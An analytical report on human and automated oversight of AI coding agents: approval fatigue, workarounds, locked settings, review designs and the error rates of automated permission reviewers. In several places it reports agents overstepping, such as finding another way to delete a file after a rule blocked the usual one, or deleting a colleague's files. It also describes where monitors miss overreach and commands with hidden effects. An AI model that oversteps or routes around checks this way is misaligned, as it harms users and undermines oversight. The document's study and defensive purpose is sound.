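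People who work around security often care about it. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described taking steps to protect it. Yet 53 said that security measures had blocked their work, and 43 had turned to unofficial methods as a result. Thirteen mentioned staff using a colleague's account because their own took too long to set up. One new team member waited about four months for access and left shortly after getting it.

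The researchers use the term "shadow security" for the measures employees devise to replace rules they can't work with. One employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted the copy as a precaution, but the stick could have been lost or stolen before then. Managers often went along with such practices because they also valued getting the work done. The participants were volunteers from one company, and the counts reflect what came up in interviews rather than how often each practice occurred. A broader study, *Comply or die is dead*, drew on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees and also identified conflict with productive work as the main reason people broke security rules.

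According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approving their agents' prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer began building a filter in which a small AI model would approve the 90 percent of actions that were routine and send sensitive ones to a person on Slack. The engineer accepted the need for a check but wanted one that took less time, and dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

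The closest parallel to approval prompts is barcode scanning in hospitals. Nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, and the computer warns them if the two don't match the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround at five US hospitals, based on observing and interviewing nurses, attending staff meetings and analyzing the system's records. In one month's records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the medicines they gave.

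Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorframes or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose and patient for high-risk medicines. The second nurse sometimes confirmed without looking at the medicine, much like a developer who clicks "yes" without reading the command.

The 10.3 percent figure excludes some of the most worrying cases. When a nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorframe, the system records a successful match, not an override, even though nobody has checked who is in the bed. Standing rules create a similar gap, because a company's approval rate covers only the commands that trigger a prompt and excludes those its developers are no longer asked about.

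Many of the nurses' workarounds had ordinary causes, such as torn labels, chewed wristbands, dead scanner batteries and lost wireless connections. An override often isn't an error, since the medicine may be correct even if its label is smudged. Approval prompts usually work as intended, and people avoid them because there are too many. But a sandbox that blocks a project's tests is more like a scanner with a dead battery. In either case, telling people to follow the rules helps little if they can't do their work that way.

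### When is a workaround reasonable?

Whether a prompt is worth answering depends on what it protects. By Herley's standard, prompts are hardly worth answering if the web shop's agent works in a disposable sandbox with a copy of the code, some invented orders, no passwords and no connection to anything else. Most developers seem to agree. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

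The sandbox has to be truly isolated, though. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that leaked credentials shared with the sandbox and others that deleted project files inside it. The developer can replace a sandbox but can't take back a leaked password. If someone might add the agent's code to the live shop, the developer still has to check it first.

Outside a sandbox, a narrow rule can be reasonable too. Allowing `git status` removes a prompt that would almost never prevent harm, and if Turan's model of a reviewer who tires is right, it saves attention for a prompt that might. Allowing all Python commands also removes the prompts that might prevent harm. A rule can also outlast the situation it was meant for. If a developer writes one for a project with only test data but saves it for every project, it will still apply when the agent first connects to live orders.

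One argument for bypass mode is that many of its users weren't checking commands anyway. If a developer catches 5 percent of dangerous commands when prompted, turning the prompts off lets through only that additional 5 percent. The people who switch may also be the ones who read the prompts least, in which case the average catch rate overstates how much protection they lose.

The argument fails when the workaround removes more than the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues explain that in Codex's Full Access mode, the environment no longer enforces any rules, and the user relies on the model's training to follow policy. A sandbox protects users even if they never read a prompt, so a developer who switches to Full Access only to avoid the prompts also loses that protection.

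### Do locked settings stop it?

Companies can take the choice away from their developers. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes settings that an organization installs on every developer's machine to override almost anything the developer chooses. Administrators can use them to turn off bypass mode in Claude Code and make the tool ignore the developer's own permission rules. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* describes similar controls for a widely used code editor.

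A company can also set restrictions as defaults instead of requirements. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that users can't override requirements but can change defaults during a session, and that the defaults return the next time Codex starts. This at least prevents a safeguard from staying off in later sessions because someone forgot to turn it back on. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

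These locks can stop a particular behavior in a particular product, but they can't make anyone read what they approve or run. A developer who can no longer use bypass mode may approve every prompt by reflex, paste the agent's commands into a terminal or switch to another tool. Locks that forbid particular commands also have gaps, because many commands can have the same effect. In some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, a rule blocked the usual way of deleting a file and the agent found another way.

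Strict rules also have drawbacks. Garner Health's platform engineering manager told Vorwerck that before the company adopted auto mode, managing permissions meant writing lists of approved commands by hand and watching the agent's combined commands get rejected. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto toward skipping the checks entirely. Both accounts come from satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose, and neither includes a count of people who evaded the rules.

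Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls may prevent workarounds but also anger employees and deepen their distrust of the security team. Their interviews make this plausible, but they didn't compare employees before and after a company locked its settings. They recommend treating workarounds as evidence of where the official rules don't fit.

Many employees already use AI tools that their employers don't control:

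- Dynamic Business reports that, in a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in early 2026, 88 percent of those with AI tools from their employer also used personal ones for work, mainly to save time.
- According to Deel, Verizon found from network traffic that 67 percent of people who used AI on company devices did so through personal accounts.
- TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) gives a lower figure of 47 percent, from the security company Netskope.
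- Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which only 40 percent of companies had bought official AI subscriptions, but employees at more than 90 percent used personal tools for work.

The last figure counts companies, so it doesn't show what share of employees used these tools. The others show that personal use is common, but they count a person who asks a chatbot to reword an email the same as one who runs an unrestricted coding agent. They also don't show that locked settings caused the personal use. Many people may use a personal account because they prefer its model or already pay for it, and personal use may be just as common at companies that don't lock any settings.

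Whether a lock reduces harm depends on how much work it drives away. Take the work that developers currently do in bypass mode. Let *r* be the share of harm that the lock prevents in the work that stays, *m* the share of work that moves to personal tools, and *k* how many times as much harm that work does there as it did in bypass mode. If *k* is at least 1, the lock reduces total harm only if

*m* < *r* / (*k* − 1 + *r*)

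If the lock only restores prompts that catch 13.6 percent of harmful steps, and personal tools are twice as harmful, the lock does more harm than good once about 12 percent of the work moves to them. If the lock also keeps on a sandbox that prevents half of the remaining harm, up to 36 percent of the work could move before the company was worse off. So a company gains more from locking the sandbox than from locking the prompts, unless the sandbox blocks so much useful work that more people switch to personal tools.

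A search found no study that measures *m* or *k*. A large company could estimate *m* by locking the settings for some teams a few months before others, in random order. It would then compare how much agent work the teams did in the company's tool, how often they ran commands in an ordinary terminal, and how much traffic they sent to personal AI accounts. Anthropic or OpenAI could count the bypass sessions that disappeared, but neither could see whether the same developers had moved to a rival's product. Only the employer could see that, and only on its own devices and network.

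## Which designs get people to check?

A company can lock its settings so that approval prompts keep appearing, but its developers can still click yes without reading them. To catch a dangerous step, a person has to notice the request, understand it, compare it with what they wanted and be able to refuse it. Most designs help with only one or two of these.

The usual approval prompt does little more than let people refuse. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 15 systems with approval prompts request approval for one command or call at a time, and the simplest offer only "allow" and "deny". Some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted another option, to tell the agent what to do instead.

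### Approving a plan

If the agent presents a plan, the user can refuse before the agent does any work. A plan also uses terms close to the user's own request, which makes the two easier to compare. A developer who reads "remove the unused order tables" in a short plan may remember that the tax report needs one of them.

The number of choices in a plan could explain why Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests. If a plan contains *k* choices and the user objects to each with probability *f*, the chance that they reject the plan is

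1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If *f* is 3 percent, users would reject 39 percent of plans that contain 16 choices. Both of Anthropic's figures could therefore come from people who check plans no more carefully than commands.

Many of the rejections are probably a matter of taste, such as a developer preferring a different software library. Someone who objects to the library has read at least part of the plan, but might not notice a dangerous step in it. Anthropic could test this by planting a dangerous step in a random sample of plans and measuring how much more often users reject those plans than the rest.

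*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could tell their judgment was needed, and that having the controls wasn't enough.

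A plan may make an agent safer without making its user more watchful. Perhaps people corrected bad plans, or agents behaved better with a plan to follow. Either would be useful, but a plan doesn't replace checking what the agent does later.

Experienced developers already use plans this way. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 of them and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The interviews show that developers try to prevent mistakes as well as catch them, but don't show how often the developers succeed.

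### Clearer displays of the agent's work

Making it easier to see what an agent has done could also help users understand and check its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this idea in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, people used a web-browsing agent that kept a long log of its steps. Person and agent together got the task wrong in 16 of 31 completed attempts.

The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements along with any assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answer was correct.

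| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was used with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can lay out sensible steps without showing that the agent did one of them badly.

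For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log. Accuracy was barely higher than with the log alone, at 77 percent against 73. Over all answers, people took an average of 221 seconds instead of 233, and their confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 7.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers both with the display and with only the log. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the log. The display saved some time, but it also made people more confident when they missed an error. The time saved isn't worth that added confidence if a confident user then skips some other check.

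### Showing the consequence

A prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. They attribute the problem to prompts that show commands instead of the effects on a person's files.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval prompt that shows what approving a request would do. For example, when the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, the prompt quotes the user's instruction to send only summary totals and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it shows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the records that support this description. The prompt doesn't label the request a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

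This was the fourth version in their experiment with 80 volunteers, and it did best:

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False alarms | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence added about eight points to the catch rate, but after adjustment the plausible range ran from a loss of four points to a gain of 20. This study had 120 bad requests per version, but by the formula for comparing two catch rates, a reliable test of an eight-point gain would need about 455, even if every decision were independent.

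The statement may have a real benefit because it saves people work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. The consequence prompt was faster to use than the log, which fits this account. The prompt didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either version.

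The statement also has to be correct, as it always was in the experiment. In practice, a program has to work out the consequence by tracking where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' program detected 89 percent of 120 violations in a separate test. If people catch 76 percent of the bad requests that come with a correct statement, they would catch 68 percent of all bad requests, plus any they spotted without help. That is hardly better than with the full log. A wrong statement could be worse than none, because people may trust it and stop looking. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

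### Dry runs and undo

A dry run shows what a command would do without letting it take effect. For `make clean`, the built-in version prints `rm -rf build/ uploads/`, which shows that `uploads/` would be deleted but not what is in it. A better version would run the command on a copy of the files and report that it had deleted 2,300 of the merchants' photos.

Dry runs help people understand what a step will do, but some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be partly carried out as a test. A dry run can also behave differently from the real run, for example if the variable `DIR` holds a folder name on the copy but is empty on the live server. And it gives the developer something else to read, such as a report of 40 changed files, which they may skip too.

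Undo works differently, because it makes a missed mistake cheaper instead of helping anyone catch it beforehand. Write *L* for the loss from a dangerous step, *U* for the cost of undoing it, and *d* for the chance that someone notices in time. With a catch rate of *c*, undo prevents more loss than an approval prompt if

*d* > *c* × *L* / (*L* − *U*)

Suppose reconstructing the web shop's orders takes 16 hours and restoring a saved copy takes half an hour. If users catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands at the prompt, undo saves more time on average if people notice the damage in time in more than 14 percent of cases. A missing table of live orders should be easy to notice, but a changed price in one row may not be.

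Undo can't make a leaked password secret again or unsend a message. It also fails if the agent can delete the saved copies, so they need to be stored where the agent can't reach them. A team could then reserve approval prompts for the steps that undo can't reverse. With fewer requests, people might also give each one more attention.

### Review after the fact

Someone has to discover what went wrong before they can undo it. The simplest aid is a list of what the agent did. At the end of Yan's experiment, participants went through such a list and marked each action as fine, unwanted or uncertain.

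In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) built a more detailed version called AgentTrace. It shows a timeline of the agent's actions, the files and services it touched, the permissions it used, and any changes that remain after the task. Twelve people reviewed three tasks that an agent had completed. In one, the agent had set up a service on the user's computer but left a network port open and a program running in the background. Participants reviewed each task both with AgentTrace and with an ordinary chat summary and simple log.

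| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the agent's actions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the cleanup plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These gains are large and relevant. With the summary, people made vague plans such as "I would uninstall it", whereas with AgentTrace they more often named the settings file or background program that needed attention.

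However, the score for risky actions doesn't count false alarms, so someone who called every action risky would have scored well. Participants also knew their job was to look for problems, whereas a developer who has just received a working program may never open the trace. Still, reviewing a task once at the end is less work than answering 60 prompts along the way, so people may be more willing to do it.

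The drawback is that the user can no longer refuse a step, such as sending customer data to a stranger, because the trace shows it only after the agent has taken it.

### Making people think first

Other designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, require some thought before a person can accept an AI system's proposal. They are meant to help people notice the proposal and compare it with their own judgment.

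In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three quarters of the time. Some people saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

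When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, 64 percent of answers followed its advice if that advice appeared immediately, compared with 48 percent under the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised correct answers from 8 to 27 percent. But people without AI got 49 percent right on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably.

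Forcing may also have made people somewhat more likely to reject good advice. Over all the questions, people with forcing scored 57 percent and those without it scored 56 percent. Given how much better the people with forcing did when the AI was wrong, they must have done roughly five points worse when it was right.

To answer first at an approval prompt, developers would have to write their own command before seeing the agent's, which would remove much of the reason to use an agent. A delay is easier to add. But in OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed approval, so a 30-second wait at each prompt would add six hours over those 10,000 actions.

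Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants who saw AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from those recommendations, and they did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that in Buçinca's work, too, people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. If this holds for agents, forcing would help least with users who aren't inclined to think a step through, even though they need the most help.

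Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to an AI system's plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the work, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions. A second group had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

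People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the "what if" questions. Neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions, although the paper concludes that asking about assumptions works best. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who got the assumption questions judged less accurately than people who got none. That may be a coding error, because the same analysis also showed the harder tasks as easier.

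Dropouts may also have skewed the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with assumption questions. If the groups began at the same size, at least a quarter of the people asked about assumptions dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more patient.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to which design works. Participants in this study found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the group that received them accepted more flawed work than any other. In the meal experiment, people who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

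### Typing a number, a name or a prediction

Many companies use a small forcing step called number matching to protect logins. The login page displays a number, and the user has to type it into an app on their phone. This defends against an attacker who has stolen a password and sends one login request after another, hoping the owner will eventually tap "approve". The owner can't approve by reflex because the number is on the attacker's screen.

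An agent's approval prompt lacks this separation. The developer who started the session would see the number right next to the command, so copying it would prove only that they had looked at the number. It would be better to have them type something that identifies the command's target, as some websites do when they ask for a project's name before deleting it. A developer who has to type `shop_live` to delete `legacy_orders` will probably realize which database the command affects. If every prompt required this, though, people would soon copy the name without thinking. A search found no catch rate for either kind of typing at an agent's prompt.

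A more demanding version asks users to predict what will happen. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an existing tool for programmers that runs AI-written code step by step and stops at certain points until the user predicts the value of a variable. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the DEF CON security conference, proposes something similar for agents. Before approving an action, the user types in plain language what they expect the agent to do. The test then compares this prediction with what the agent actually does, not with the agent's own description.

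Asking the developer to predict what a command will do could help with `make clean`. The developer would type "deletes the build folder", a dry run would show that the command also deletes `uploads/`, and the program could point out the mismatch. Without the dry run, the prediction would only record the developer's mistaken belief. The program would also have to judge whether a loosely worded prediction matches the dry run, which could produce many false alarms.

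Sabri plans to compare ordinary confirmation with predictions and with questions written by the agent, since a hijacked agent could write questions that steer the user toward saying yes. The planted misbehavior includes secretly changing a command's inputs and omitting side effects from summaries. The test also counts how often people flag harmless requests. A pilot uses high school computer science classes. Sabri's abstracts describe the method but give no results, so it isn't yet known whether predictions help people catch more of the misbehavior.

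### Planting dangerous requests

The seeded tests that researchers use to measure attention might also improve it. Airports do something like this with baggage screeners, occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. A company could plant fake dangerous commands among its developers' prompts, make sure they never run, and tell anyone who approves one what they missed. Developers would then see commands that look dangerous more often and get feedback that ordinary approvals don't give them.

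The best evidence for feedback comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed nearly twice as many silent flaws after seeing how they had done. Everyone got the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The improvement also might not last. One person they interviewed said that discovering a made-up citation "snapped me out of it", but the researchers couldn't tell whether such renewed care lasts beyond the incident.

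Planted requests would take little time to answer. If a developer sees 200 prompts a day, adding 22 fakes would make about one prompt in ten dangerous. Answering the fakes would take about three minutes a day, at eight seconds each. But someone who expects danger that often will probably also refuse harmless commands more often, as players did in the scalex.dev game, where a third of commands were threats.

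Measuring how often people catch fakes takes fewer of them. A developer who gets two a day sees about 40 in a month, enough to estimate a catch rate of 13.6 percent to within about 11 percentage points either way. For a team of 25, the margin is about two points. A manager could therefore learn how well the team checks but could not rank its members, and trying to rank them might encourage people to refuse everything.

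### A second person

A second person might catch a dangerous request that the first one misses. They could also know something the first doesn't, or have the authority to refuse. Hospitals have long relied on having a second person check when nurses give high-risk medicines, so there is some evidence on how this works in practice.

*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The rate with two checkers was 29 percent lower, or about one fewer error per 1,160 medicines. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from two checkers to one. Staff then reported four errors in seven months, compared with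 five in the same months a year earlier. With so few errors, the hospital could have missed even a large effect.

A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it covered didn't establish whether the two nurses had checked independently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that nurses frequently do the checks together or skip them when other work is pressing. The disappointing results may therefore reflect how hospitals carry out the second check more than what an independent one could achieve.

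A second check also spreads responsibility, so each person may rely on the other. Software could reduce this problem by hiding the first person's answer from the second. Every request would still take up two people's time, and the agent would have to wait for the slower one. That would be far too much for most commands, but it might be worthwhile for a few actions a month, such as deleting a live database.

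### Ranking the designs by their evidence

The ranking below reflects how strongly the evidence suggests that each design helps people catch more bad steps. It leaves out undo, which doesn't depend on people catching those steps beforehand, and rules that users write in advance, which let through the most overreach in Yan's experiment.

| Design | Condition it mainly helps | Best evidence | Main weakness |
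|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full context and consequences | Understanding, comparing | Catch rate of 76%, against 45% with a plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | Gain over a full log is uncertain |
| 2. Cognitive forcing | Noticing, comparing | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64% (Buçinca and colleagues) | No reliable benefit in two later studies |
| 3. Planted requests with feedback | Noticing | Flaws fixed rose from 28% to 51% (Dissanayake and colleagues) | No comparison group |
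| 4. Review after the fact | Understanding | 3.8 of 5 risky actions found instead of 2.1 (Peng and Li) | Too late to refuse |
| 5. Approving a plan | Comparing, refusing | Fewer problematic actions (Chen and colleagues) | Smaller gains in stopping them |
| 6. A second person | Noticing, refusing | 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines instead of 2.98 | Evidence insufficient overall |
| 7. Checklist display | Understanding | 13 of 24 errors caught with or without it (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | More confidence in missed errors |
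| 8. Dry runs, typed names and predictions | Varies | No measured catch rate | Untested |

The consequence prompt ranks first because its test was the closest to real approval decisions and, unlike the AgentTrace test, counted false alarms. But the volunteers' only task was to judge requests, half of which were bad. They had already noticed the prompt, and Anthropic's testers seem to have failed most often at that step.

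If developers read only one prompt in five, and better information raises the catch rate on those from 45 to 76 percent, the overall catch rate rises from 9 to 15 percent. Reading twice as many prompts with the old information would raise it slightly more, to 18 percent, and doing both would raise it to 30 percent. The designs most likely to get people to read prompts are those that force them to, use planted requests, or show fewer prompts, but no one has yet tested these on busy developers who rarely see a dangerous command.

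## Does an automated reviewer check better than the user?

A second AI model can read the approval requests if busy developers won't. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents with such a reviewer. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. Independent tests with vague requests produced much worse results. In one, the reviewers in three coding agents approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

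### How the reviewers work

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most of the project without review. Shell commands and most other actions go to a separate model, which compares them with the user's messages and a list of rules about what to block. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from this model so that a persuasive explanation can't influence its decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Without this information, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

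The reviewer's quick first pass gives a yes or no and errs toward blocking. Only the actions it flags get a second pass, in which the model reasons before deciding. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent keeps the same limits and only the reviewer of its requests changes. This reviewer does receive the results of the agent's earlier actions, and it can run read-only checks. But if a company sets up the sandbox so that the agent can reach the live database, `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;` needs no approval, so Auto-review never examines it.

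In both products, the user can still approve some actions that the reviewer blocked. Requests that reach the user this way are rare and far more likely to be dangerous than ordinary ones, which should help the user take them seriously. But a user who clicks yes by reflex can override a correct block. Codex limits this risk by applying the user's approval to a single retry, which the reviewer may block again.

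### The companies' own error rates

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March: 52 real overreaching actions | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Auto mode, March: 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | Same test as above |
| Auto mode, August: 1,053 planted commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto-review, April: synthetic overreach | 90.3% | About 0.9% of real requests |
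| Auto-review, April: synthetic prompt injection | 99.3% | Same test as above |

The 83 percent comes from the most realistic test, because Anthropic's agents had tried those 52 actions while working for its employees. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Employees had also refused some of the 52 actions at the time, so the test can't show whether the reviewer is better than a person.

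OpenAI's 99.3 percent covers attacks that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure drops to 90.2 percent when Trębacz and colleagues add destructive deletions and data tampering, although they consider most of the extra missed actions too minor to block.

Anthropic could have caught more overreaching actions by accepting more false alarms. The first pass alone missed only 6.6 percent of them, but it also refused 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. If an agent proposed 10,000 actions and ten were dangerous, the first pass alone would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly stop about 850 others. With the second pass, the reviewer would catch about eight and wrongly stop about 40. Missing roughly one more dangerous action to avoid about 800 interruptions is sensible for most coding, but not when that action deletes a company's only copy of its orders.

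### Testers and reviewer on the same commands

The August experiment is the only one of these tests that compares people and an automated reviewer on the same commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and that its catch rate didn't fall as sessions went on, whereas the testers' did. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had let through.

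By these counts, the testers would also have added little as a second check. If each command had needed approval from both the reviewer and the tester, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of the 116 that it allowed, so the commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

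However, the experiment may overstate how well the reviewer works. Anthropic planted the dangerous commands, so they probably had little to do with the tester's request, and a reviewer that compares each action with the user's request should spot them easily. When an agent oversteps on its own, the action is usually related to the task. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the August version.

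### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

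Because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would turn up in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. This happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

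People also choose different modes for different work. Anthropic tells users to review important production changes themselves. If many users do, manual sessions would include more work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious, and manual review would look worse even if both modes stopped mistakes equally well.

The grading may favor auto mode too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. A grading model that made the same mistake would count the harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades.

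### Vague requests

Anthropic tried to fix these misreadings by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the weakness directly with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of the ones that went too far.

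More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Even among the 160 actions the reviewer judged, it missed 70.3 percent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the good ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the requests they used were much more ambiguous than ordinary ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with a newer version of Claude Code and extended it to Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer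 approved.

Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 overreaching actions, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. None of the three was reliably more likely to block a bad action than a good one. The reason is that 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained. The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and submitted the same actions again:

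| Reviewer | Bad actions approved, original request | Bad actions approved, rule stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence that stated the rule made the reviewers both stricter and less of a nuisance. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't have this effect. With the stronger model, Codex approved 82 of the 84 bad actions, up from 77 in a repeat of the original test. When all three agents did the tasks again with the rule in the request, they proposed no overreaching actions in 384 attempts.

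Users can't expect quite this much from their own instructions, because Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. The samples are small, and Claude Code's reviewer was inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs under the original requests. The researchers also set Codex to review commands inside the sandbox, which it doesn't normally do.

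Users should have an advantage over the reviewer when a request is vague, since they know whose files they meant. But they would still have to notice that the list includes a colleague's files. We don't know how often they would notice, because neither research team had people judge the same actions.

### Commands that hide their effect

Like a person, an automated reviewer that reads only the command `make clean` can't tell what it will delete. For *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Of the dangerous tasks, 71.6 percent ended in harm with no reviewer, compared with 62.7 percent with auto mode.

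The researchers' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8 percent, and Caper blocked only 1 percent of the safe twins. When the researchers had a model predict the effects instead, harm fell just as far, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. So the reviewer needed a report of the command's actual effects to tell a dangerous tool from a safe one.

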